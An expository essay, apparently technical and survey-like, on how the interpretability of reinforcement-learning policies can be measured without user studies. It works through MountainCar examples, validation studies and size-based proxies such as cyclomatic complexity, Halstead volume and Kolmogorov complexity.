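# Measuring how interpretable a learned policy is without user studies

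## Policies and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes a state, a set of numbers or facts describing its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates deterministic policies, which give one action per state, from stochastic ones, which give a probability for each action. The policies discussed here are mostly deterministic.

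In much current work, the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of learned numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do by reading them. Some researchers therefore write policies as trees, formulas or short programs, because they believe people can understand those. Testing this with people is slow and expensive, so they want a measure of interpretability that a computer can calculate.

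### A small task and two policies

A standard practice problem called MountainCar is small enough to work through by hand. A car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on the hill to its right. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page in the documentation of a widely used library of test environments, gives the state as two numbers. Position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, with the flag at 0.5. Velocity runs from −0.07 to 0.07, and negative values mean that the car is moving left. The agent has three actions: push left (numbered 0), do nothing (1) and push right (2). Every step costs one point of reward, so faster is better, and an attempt ends after 200 steps whether or not the car has arrived. Each step changes the state like this:

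- new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
- new position = position + new velocity

The engine changes the car's velocity by at most 0.001 per step, and the slope changes it by up to 0.0025. The car starts at rest near the valley floor. If it only pushes right, it soon passes a position, about −0.39, beyond which the slope's pull is stronger than the engine's push, and it then rolls back down. To get out, it has to rock from side to side and build up speed.

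The obvious rule is to keep pushing whichever way the car is already going. This is **policy A**:

- if velocity is below 0, push left; otherwise push right.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give nearly the same rule, with a random push when the velocity is exactly zero, and call it the optimal solution, which is probably too strong. Hein and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, searched for short formulas that solve a version of the task with a continuously variable push. Pushing in the direction of the velocity got the car to the top, but other formulas got it there in fewer steps.

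**Policy B** comes from Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, who print it as an example. It computes one score per action and takes the action with the largest score:

- left = 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- nothing = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
- right = −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

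Here are both policies in five states, with B's scores rounded.

| Position | Velocity | Left | Nothing | Right | B's action | A's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.53 | 0.44 | right | right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.98 | 0.27 | left | left |
| −1.0 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.65 | 0.73 | right | left |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.40 | 0.14 | left | right |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 | nothing | right |

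The two policies behave much alike near the valley floor but differ on the slopes. On either side, B reverses its push before the car has come to rest, and it stops pushing altogether when the car is climbing fast towards the flag. These patterns are hard to see from B's nine coefficients, although anyone with a calculator can work out what B does in any given state.

### The forms a policy can take

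Policy A is nearly the smallest possible decision tree. A decision tree consists of nested if-then tests that end in actions, and each test in an ordinary tree uses one input. An oblique tree has the same structure, but each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Policy B is a linear map, meaning each of its scores is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

A policy's class describes how the policy is written, and the same behaviour can often be written in several of these forms. For example, B scores "right" above "left" exactly when 39.067 × velocity − 1.732 × position is more than 0.521, which is an oblique test. Two more oblique tests compare the other pairs of scores, so an oblique tree with three tests can reproduce B exactly.

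A programmatic policy is a program, often in a small language made for the task. *TIDE* (2026), which describes a system that gets language models to write decision rules, prints one for MountainCar. The program has seven named constants, a few if-statements and comments such as "On left slope: push left to gain potential energy". It also takes the previous action as an input but never uses it. Programs can contain other forms too. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents programs for deciding which factory job to run next, and one of their if-conditions is an oblique test on a weighted sum of five quantities.

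A neural network policy passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. For MountainCar, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a network with hidden layers of 24 and 48 units, which has about 1,400 weights and constants, compared with B's nine. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point out that a neural network is also a program, in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes, so being a program is not enough to make a policy readable.

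A readable policy can be trained either directly or as a stand-in for a policy that nobody can read. In Saulières's survey, 54 works take the first approach and 34 take the second.

Making the stand-in is called distillation, and it usually works by training a smaller student policy to imitate a trained network, which acts as the expert. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the experimenter records the expert at work and fits the student to the recorded pairs of state and action. The student will make some mistakes, and these lead it into states that the recording does not cover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger to address this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger lets the student act, labels the states it reaches with the expert's actions, adds them to the data and refits the student,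 then repeats the process. Q-DAgger, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also weights each state by how much reward a mistake there could lose. The weight is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expert's expected total reward from state s and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward after first taking action a, so the difference is the expected loss from the worst available action. A small tree can then use its few tests on the states where the choice matters. Bastani and colleagues found that their version for trees, VIPER, produced trees about ten times smaller than DAgger's. A person who understands the student understands the original network only to the extent that the two agree.

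### Simulatability and decomposability

The definitions this field relies on most for what it means to understand a policy such as B come from Lipton (2016). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* criticizes papers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they mean by it. Lipton was writing about models that make predictions, and set reinforcement learning aside, but the definitions apply to policies with little change.

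A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. For a policy, the input is a state and the output is an action. Lipton notes that this covers both the work of computing a single output and the size of the whole model. In a decision tree, the two can differ greatly. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 tests, but computing one action uses only ten of them, so a person could follow any single decision in a minute but never hold the whole policy in mind. In policy B the two coincide, since every action uses all nine coefficients. Kohler and colleagues based their computed measures on these two senses of simulatability.

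Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is vague but thinks this matters less than one might fear, because human capacity is so limited that disagreement over what counts as reasonable can only span a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that no class of model is inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should therefore specify in which sense.

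Lipton's other relevant definition is decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Policy A meets it easily, since its one test is whether the car is moving left. Policy B is much less decomposable than it first appears. Across their full ranges, velocity moves the "left" score about two and a half times as much as position does, even though its coefficient is about thirty times as large (−30.830 against 0.969), because velocity covers a range of only 0.14 and position a range of 1.8. A more serious problem is that adding the same weighted sum to all three scores would change every coefficient without changing any action, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, not any single coefficient. I think the weights of a linear policy are mostly unreadable when it picks the largest of several scores, though people often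 treat them as readable.

Simulatability and decomposability do not always occur together, and neither is quite what people tend to want from an understandable policy. Someone could compute B's action correctly in a hundred states without noticing that the car turns round early on the slopes, or knowing why it must sometimes drive away from the flag. But simulatability is easy to test, which is a large practical advantage. A tester shows a person the policy and a state, asks for the action, and marks the answer right or wrong.

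### Testing with people and without

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of interpretability into three levels. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which people, ideally experts in the field, do a real task with the model's help and the experimenter measures how well they do it. The standard example is doctors making diagnoses.

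Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output from its explanation and an input. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to be different. For policy B, a forward question might be what it does at position 0 when the car is moving right at 0.01, and the answer is that it pushes left. The matching counterfactual question is which velocities at that position would make it push right instead. The answer is anything from about 0.013 to 0.048, above which B stops pushing. Working this out takes much more algebra than the forward question, though both questions are trivial for policy A.

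Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property, such as the depth of a tree, as a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim say this suits model classes and properties that someone has already validated, for instance in human-grounded experiments. A researcher who shows that a new method yields smaller trees has shown an improvement in interpretability only if somebody has established that people understand smaller trees better. They make exceptions for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is broad and could cover much of the work on interpretable policies.

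Researchers still want to measure interpretability without user studies because experiments with people take time and money and often need approval from an ethics board. Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 policies for their comparison, too many for a panel of participants to read. Recruitment is also difficult because participants have to know both the task and the notation. Bashir and colleagues suggest that systematic studies of programmatic policies are scarce because they would need human programmers. Their own test programs play a real-time strategy game, so a programmer who has never played one would also struggle to understand them. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that specialists may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller and more opaque one. If so, a result from one group of readers may not hold for another with different expertise.

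Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* how to define and measure the interpretability of policies without user studies. They said that the field had no agreed definitions and few tools for comparing, say, a tree with a program.

Most claims of interpretability are not tested on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They found that 128 of these, or 0.7%, included any kind of human study. Their search covers the whole field, not just policies, and a keyword search will miss some studies, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion.

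Sometimes the claim is true by definition. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, define an interpretable policy as a decision tree with linear tests (an oblique tree, in the terms used above) and measure its complexity by its depth. The conclusion in their title is therefore about such trees, and Kohler and colleagues reasonably ask how anyone knows that people can understand them. Other papers support the claim by citing earlier ones. *Scheduling That Speaks* cites previous work for the view that programs are more interpretable than neural policies, and leaves human studies to future work.

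*ReShap* (2026) is one of the exceptions, as it includes a study where participants worked out an Atari agent's actions by hand from its written policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) is more typical. It measures interpretability by the number of leaves on a tree and lists as a limitation that nobody has checked this number against human understanding.

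## What it takes to show that a measure tracks human understanding

A measure is valid to the degree that it tracks what people use it to measure. For a measure of a policy's interpretability, that is how well people do a stated task with the written policy.

### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest support for a measure is that it looks plausible, which psychologists call face validity. Counting the constants in a policy gives 1 for policy A, 9 for policy B and about 1,400 for the MountainCar network, which is the order most people would put them in anyway. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this as a first test, but note that it cannot settle whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. Some plausible measures also fail to track understanding. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) describes an earlier experiment that compared how well professional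 developers understood code with 121 measures, including the number of lines and the number of independent paths through the code. No single measure captured understandability, though combinations did somewhat better.

Two measures can agree with each other without either one tracking human understanding. A full decision tree of depth *d* has 2^*d* leaves, so depth and leaf count always rank full trees in the same order, however well people understand them. Both numbers also stay the same if someone renames "velocity" to "x2", which would probably make the tree much harder to understand.

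Another approach is to take policies that the researcher assumes differ in interpretability and check that the measure separates them, for instance by giving every large network a worse score than every small tree. The researcher can also create the difference, as Bashir and colleagues did by obfuscating programs. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which builds automatic scores for AI-written text, uses two numbers for this. Sensitivity is the share of texts whose score drops when someone deliberately makes them worse. Stability is one minus the average change in score after a rewording that should not affect quality. For a policy written as a program, adding pointless steps should worsen the score, while swapping two independent lines should not. But a plain line count would pass both tests. The approach also relies on an untested assumption about what people find hard.

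The only direct evidence that a measure tracks human understanding is that it predicts how people perform on policies that weren't used to build it. The other three kinds of evidence don't involve observing readers. The policies have to be new because a formula with ten adjustable weights can usually match the results for ten policies perfectly and still be useless for predicting the results for an eleventh.

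*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, provides direct evidence for a measure that scores individual units of vision networks. In the human version of the test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it more. In the automatic version, a program makes the choice by rating how similar the images look. The researchers computed the automatic score for units that nobody had tested, selected the highest and lowest scorers in two networks, and then tested those units with 236 participants. The correlation between the automatic scores and people's results was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation.

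Selecting only the extremes tends to inflate a correlation. But the score's correlation with human results also reached 0.80 on the 767 units that people had already judged for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). The human results are noisy because each unit received only about 30 judgements, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.82.

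### The task matters

People can do several things with a written policy, and a measure might predict success at one and not another:

- compute the action in a given state
- foresee how the action would change if an input changed
- spot a fault in the policy
- judge whether the policy is safe to use

Suppose someone writes a MountainCar policy as a table with 100 bands of position and 100 of velocity. A reader can look up one cell to find the action for a given state, or to find what the policy would do if the input changed in a particular way. But finding a wrong entry could mean reading all 10,000 cells.

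Policy B has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a typing error changed its −30.830 to +30.830, the policy would push right at position −0.5 and velocity −0.02, where the car is rolling left and B should push left. A reader could compute the wrong action as easily as the correct one and might never notice the error. The same mistake would turn policy A into "if velocity is below 0, push right", which anyone who knows the task would question.

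Even policy A is hard to judge for safety, if safety means that the car always arrives within 200 steps. Applying the rule takes seconds, but safety also depends on the equations of motion, so someone has to simulate the car or prove a result about it.

Experiments outside reinforcement learning have found the same kind of split. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Both versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at predicting its output. But the model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom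 and three bathrooms, and people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake *less* than people who could not. The difference mostly disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd apartments, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that changing the task can reverse people's preferences. Participants looked at pictures of meals with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its answers either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognized. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the similar meals. Those who had to decide for themselves whether a meal was high in fat trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, although they caught more of the AI's errors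 with the similar meals. A study in which people only compute a policy's actions could be similarly misleading about how useful the policy is to someone supervising a robot.

### Accuracy, time, confidence and preference

The researcher also has to choose what to record, since accuracy often varies little from one explanation to another. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of if-then rules and varied their length, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms repeated. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took, and each new concept about six. None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, probably because people were told to put accuracy ahead of speed. People did make more mistakes when asked whether a changed input would alter the verdict on a recommendation than when asked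 for a recommendation, and they took between 9 and 21 seconds longer.

Studies of computer code also support time as a measure. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, had five senior engineers rank eight pieces of Java code by difficulty and hold three rounds of discussion to reconcile their rankings. They then gave 44 students several tasks on the same code and compared each result with the engineers' ranking.

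| What the students did | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the code's output | 0.86 |
| Time to describe what the code does | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the code was | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Correctness on the syntax question | −0.37 |

The ranking is an opinion, and eight pieces of code is a small sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The poor results for the syntax questions are still a useful warning, because someone can correctly report how many tests a tree has, or whether a program uses velocity, without knowing what the policy does.

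Times vary widely between people. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reports a range of 3 to 1,649 seconds in one dataset and leaves time out of its predictions for this reason. A better remedy is to subtract each participant's average, as Lage and colleagues did, so that each reader is compared with themselves.

Confidence is less reliable. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

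Stated preference and satisfaction are also poor substitutes for performance. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared participants' ratings of an agent and its explanations with the errors they made in a test. Errors correlated at −0.39 with satisfaction during practice, −0.32 with how well people thought the explanations worked, and −0.07 with satisfaction with the agent. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 15% of the variation in errors. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), actionable explanations improved people's scores, but their survey answers did not differ significantly from those of people who got empty explanations or none.

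People's ratings of a policy may also reflect the agent's behaviour rather than how well they understand the policy. In *ReShap*, participants rated their trust in an agent after watching clips of it playing, so a policy that nobody can read could score very well.

### Two scores that failed to match people

Researchers have sometimes tested computed scores directly against people. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, borrowed their design from psychophysics, which studies how perception changes as an experimenter varies a stimulus. They compared three methods for marking the pixels that matter most to a neural network that classified faces as angry or happy. For each method, they showed people the top-ranked pixels in ten stages, from 5% up to 60%, and asked for the emotion at each stage. Each of the 62 participants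 judged 300 images. To compute the score, they gave the same partly hidden faces to the network.

People were clearly most accurate with guided backpropagation, less accurate with layerwise relevance propagation and least accurate with the plain gradient. The gaps were widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The network's accuracy showed no clear ranking, and at some stages it was highest with the plain gradient. The paper's full title ends "Are Not Correlated", but its evidence is these rankings, not a correlation coefficient.

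The network's poor accuracy makes the mismatch less damning. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, a longer account of the experiment, report that the network classified about 59% of the complete faces correctly. Answering "happy" every time would have been right for 61%. A score that depends on such a network is unlikely to rank anything reliably. The longer account also complicates the human result, because people who saw the guided backpropagation images tended to repeat the network's wrong answers more often.

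Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested more scores on more material. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of an input that would get a different prediction. For example, it might show that the model would call the same mushroom edible if it had a different smell. The researchers chose 85 counterfactual explanations from three datasets, on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The 167 participants rated them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, with about 24 people rating each explanation. The researchers averaged the five ratings and compared the result with seven standard computed scores, such as how many features change and how far the changed input is from the original.

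Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.307. This score compares the changed example's distance from its new class with its distance from the nearest other class. The other six scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. The results also conflicted between datasets, which the overall figures do not show. For mushrooms, several scores had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues read as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, the notable correlations were positive, from 0.37 to 0.52, which they read as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

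Combining the scores did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and every kind that gave usable results predicted unseen ratings worse, on average, than guessing the mean.

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset, so it cannot rule out weaker ones. It also recorded participants' opinions, which are a poor guide to their performance. It does show that these scores are not a reliable stand-in for what people think of an explanation.

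### A study that could validate a policy measure

A convincing study of policies would vary size within a class, for example with trees of 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves for the same task, and separately vary the class at equal size. Policy B suits the second comparison well because the oblique tree that reproduces it has three tests, each with two weights and a threshold, so it contains nine constants, as B does. The two policies choose the same action in every state, so any difference in how people handle them comes from the form. Different people should read each version, since anyone who has worked through one already knows something about the other.

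Testing the effect of presentation requires a separate comparison that keeps the policy fixed and changes the names, layout and comments. If people do much better with "velocity" than with "x2", a measure that gives both versions the same number misses an important influence on human understanding.

The readers should include people who can program and people who know the task, and each should attempt several of the tasks above in random order. Order matters because the students in Arvan and colleagues' study got faster during the session without becoming less accurate. The readers should not see the measure's score, since a displayed score can influence how people understand code. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) examines this effect.

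Some participants should also answer without seeing the policy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. This comparison would matter a lot in MountainCar, where someone who has played on a swing might guess most of policy A's actions without reading it.

The researchers would then fit the measure to results on some of the policies and use it to predict which of the others people find harder. They have to hold out whole policies, because if they held out only some questions, they would still be fitting the formula to how hard each policy is. They could score the predictions with Kendall's τ, as Ryan and colleagues do. This is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten held-out policies make 45 pairs,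 so a measure that orders 36 correctly and 9 wrongly scores (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6.

That 0.6 would mean little if line count also scored 0.6. Longer policies probably take longer to read, so almost any measure that grows with length will show some correlation with human performance. A new measure therefore has to beat line count on the same unseen policies. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026) is a good example of this kind of test. It examined whether warnings from tools that try to prove code correct help predict how well people understand the code, and found that they added nothing useful.

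The number of policies matters as much as the number of people. By the usual formula, a study needs about 29 policies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the measure and human understanding, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. A study with hundreds of participants but only six policies would provide very little evidence about the measure, even if readers learned a lot about those six policies.

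### Whether the result carries over

A measure validated this way is tied to the people and tasks in the study. No validation can avoid this, because understanding depends on the reader as well as the policy. However, researchers can test how far a result carries over to other people and tasks, and the evidence so far is mixed.

Lage and colleagues ran their experiments in two settings, recipes and medicines. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one setting, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both. But the settings were invented and shared the same logical structure, so this was a fairly easy test. In the study by Arvan and colleagues, the time students took to predict outputs gave the same ranking as the professionals'. Other results were less consistent. Preferences reversed between tasks in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, and the scores changed sign between mushrooms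 and obesity.

Rankings seem more likely to carry over than exact times, and a rule about one task should be tested before it is applied to another. A validated measure might therefore come with a claim such as "for programmers, this predicts which of two control policies takes longer to work through by hand". This claim is narrow, but an unvalidated measure doesn't support a broader one, since nobody knows whether it works for any reader.

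Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a way to find out which results should transfer. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's performance in each cell. Researchers could then fit a statistical model to the table to find which tasks have similar needs. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the reader's expertise and time pressure to matter, as well as whether the reader wants to understand one decision or the whole model. Filling in the table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs its own experiment with people.

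## Size and structure of the written policy

The simplest proxies for interpretability count parts of the policy's text. A script can compute these counts for thousands of policies in seconds, without recruiting readers or running the agent.

Researchers mostly measure decision trees by their number of nodes, number of leaves or depth. A leaf is a point where the tree ends in an action, and the nodes are the tests plus the leaves. Depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the top of the tree to a leaf. Policy A has one test and two leaves, so it has three nodes and a depth of 1.

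For programs and formulas, the common counts are lines and symbols. Every number, name, action and operation counts as one symbol each time it appears. A program also has a syntax tree, which records how its operations nest. In policy A, the if-else choice is at the top, the comparison is one step below it, and "velocity" and 0 are one step below that, so the syntax tree has a depth of 2. A syntax tree has nodes for the arithmetic inside a test, whereas a decision tree has a single node for the whole test.

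### Branching and vocabulary

Two older measures from software engineering try to capture more than length. Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976 to count the independent routes through a program. It treats the program as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code and whose edges are the possible moves from one piece to the next. Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, give the formula:

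- cyclomatic complexity = E − N + 2P

Here E is the number of edges, N is the number of nodes and P is the number of separate pieces in the graph, which is 1 for a single program. Policy A has four nodes (the test, the two actions and the end) and four edges, so its score is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. In practice, people start from 1 and add 1 for each "if", loop, "and" or "or".

Maurice Halstead's volume, from 1977, combines the length of a program with the size of its vocabulary:

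- volume = L × log₂ K

A program's volume is L × log₂ K, where L is the total number of symbols and K is the number of different ones. Choosing one symbol from a list of K takes log₂ K bits, so the volume estimates how many bits it takes to specify the program, as Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) explain in *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*. Policy A has six symbols, all different, so its volume is 6 × log₂ 6, or about 16 bits.

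The table gives these measures for policy A, for policy B with its three named scores, and for the oblique tree that reproduces B. "If-else" and "take the largest" each count as one operation.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | B as an oblique tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Constants | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Symbols | 6 | 37 | 34 |
| Depth of syntax tree | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 1 | 4 |
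| Halstead volume (bits) | 16 | 157 | 147 |

Cyclomatic complexity ignores arithmetic, so it is a poor choice for comparing a tree with a linear map or a network. A and B have the same number of lines, but B has a lower cyclomatic complexity, 1, because it never branches. The MountainCar network, with about 1,400 weights and constants, also scores 1 if its code uses a built-in function to replace negative values with zero. Its Halstead volume is about 60,000 bits with every multiplication written out.

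Both measures also depend on how the programmer writes the policy. Replacing "take the largest" in B with two if-statements raises its cyclomatic complexity from 1 to 3. Putting the three formulas inside "take the largest", without naming the scores, cuts B to 28 symbols and its volume to 109 bits, although many programmers would prefer the version with names.

A newer measure, Cognitive Complexity, gives extra weight to nesting. Lavazza and colleagues compare an if-statement and two loops placed one after another with the same three placed inside one another. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases, but Cognitive Complexity is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the sequence and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for the nested version, because each statement adds one point plus its level of nesting.

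### The case for size

The main theoretical argument for measuring size is that working memory is limited. Lage and colleagues cite George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. That is enough for all of policy A but not for a tree with 1,000 nodes. However, an item can be a chunk made up of several smaller pieces. Most people at first see the letters CIAFBINSA as nine items, but someone who spots the names of three American agencies sees three. The number of chunks in a policy therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

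*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for training small tree policies and explicitly assumes that smaller trees are more interpretable. It gives three reasons: Ross Quinlan argued that people cannot follow huge trees, chess experts struggled with a program that explained its play through a very complex tree, and psychologists have found that people prefer simpler explanations when all else is equal.

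These reasons are good enough when the difference in size is large. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) report that their method produces trees with 50 nodes on average, compared with 1,000 for VIPER. People are unlikely to find the larger trees easier to understand. But these reasons do not show that a 30-node tree is easier to understand than a 50-node tree, and a preference for simple explanations is not evidence of better understanding.

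Comparing policies by size is also easiest to defend within a single class, where a node or a line means roughly the same thing in every policy. Even then, different measures of size can rank policies differently. For example, a balanced tree and a chain can both have seven tests and eight leaves. In the balanced tree, every state passes through three tests. In the chain, each test but the last leads either to an action or to the next test, so the depth is 7. But if half of the remaining states leave the chain at each test, it is quicker to use on average, because the average state passes through only about two tests.

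It isn't clear which measure of size to prefer. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes work that used people's responses to choose among decision trees. The best proxy for interpretability, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, differed between datasets.

### Where size misleads

Extra text can make a policy larger and more complex without changing its behaviour. Suppose someone adds a test to policy A so that, when the velocity is negative, it pushes right if the position is below −1.5. The car can never be there, so it behaves as before, but the tree now has three leaves and a cyclomatic complexity of 3. Bashir and colleagues similarly and deliberately added 10 or 23 useless lines to computer-written policies for a strategy game, and 38 or 71 to policies written by people.

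A higher count is reasonable here, since a reader has to work out that the extra lines do nothing. The more serious problem is that a shorter program can be much harder to read. Bashir and colleagues print two C programs that list the proper subsets of a set. The ordinary one takes 13 lines, while the other, a winning entry from a contest for unreadable code, takes four.

A programmer can write the MountainCar network in a few lines by loading the weights from a file and calling a library to multiply the matrices. The line count then leaves out nearly everything that determines the action.

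Small languages made for a task raise the same problem in a milder form, because a short command is easier to read than the code it replaces only if the reader already knows what it does. In the game language that Bashir and colleagues used, a single command tells a unit to train a light fighter. One of the Java policies needs six lines to go through the units, find one of the player's idle barracks, check that there is enough money and train the fighter.

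*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of four lines of Java that fetch a web cookie and add it to a request. The lines are short and the names are clear, so they score well on readability measures. But a developer who hasn't used the library may not know whether the call that fetches the cookie can fail, return nothing or have side effects.

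An oblique tree can test a weighted sum of 50 inputs at a single node, so counting nodes favours oblique trees even though their tests are harder to work through. Marton and colleagues call such trees difficult to interpret, and Lage and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found a preference for non-oblique tests.

Banning oblique tests has a drawback too, because it can make the tree much larger. Policy B scores "left" and "right" equally along a sloping line from a velocity of about −0.040 at the left edge of the valley to 0.040 at the right edge. An ordinary tree can only approximate this line with a staircase. To stay within 0.005 of the line, the tree needs eight bands of position, each with its own velocity threshold. It takes seven tests to separate the bands and eight to check the velocity, so 15 ordinary tests replace one oblique test and still give a slightly different policy. Counting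 constants is fairer than counting nodes, since the oblique test has three constants and the staircase has 15. But this count doesn't show which is easier to read, because each step of the staircase needs only a comparison and the oblique test needs arithmetic.

Policy A is short partly because the simulator supplies the velocity as an input. If the agent saw only camera images, it would need another component to locate the car in two successive frames and work out how far it had moved, and that component might be a neural network much larger than the policy. In the extreme case, someone could define an input called "best action" and write a policy that returns it.

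Policies for games often look smaller because their line counts exclude the code that prepares their inputs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) prints a policy for a card game called Yokai. The program receives the position of every card, a table of which cards touch and a list of legal moves. Its line count excludes the code that produces these inputs, although a person needs to know what they mean to follow the policy. Two size counts are comparable only if the policies start from the same inputs, so a careful report would list those inputs next to the count.

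### The shortest possible description

One response to these problems is to measure the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the same behaviour as the policy, regardless of how the policy was written. This length is called Kolmogorov complexity, and it is the ideal version of description length. Useless lines in the written policy don't affect it, since the shortest program has none.

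The shortest length still depends on the language, though only up to a constant. Suppose that the shortest program for a policy in language M has 500 bits, and that someone writes an interpreter for M in language L. The interpreter followed by the 500-bit program is a valid way to write the policy in L. The shortest program in L can therefore be longer than 500 bits by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, which gives:

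- |K_L(policy) − K_M(policy)| ≤ c

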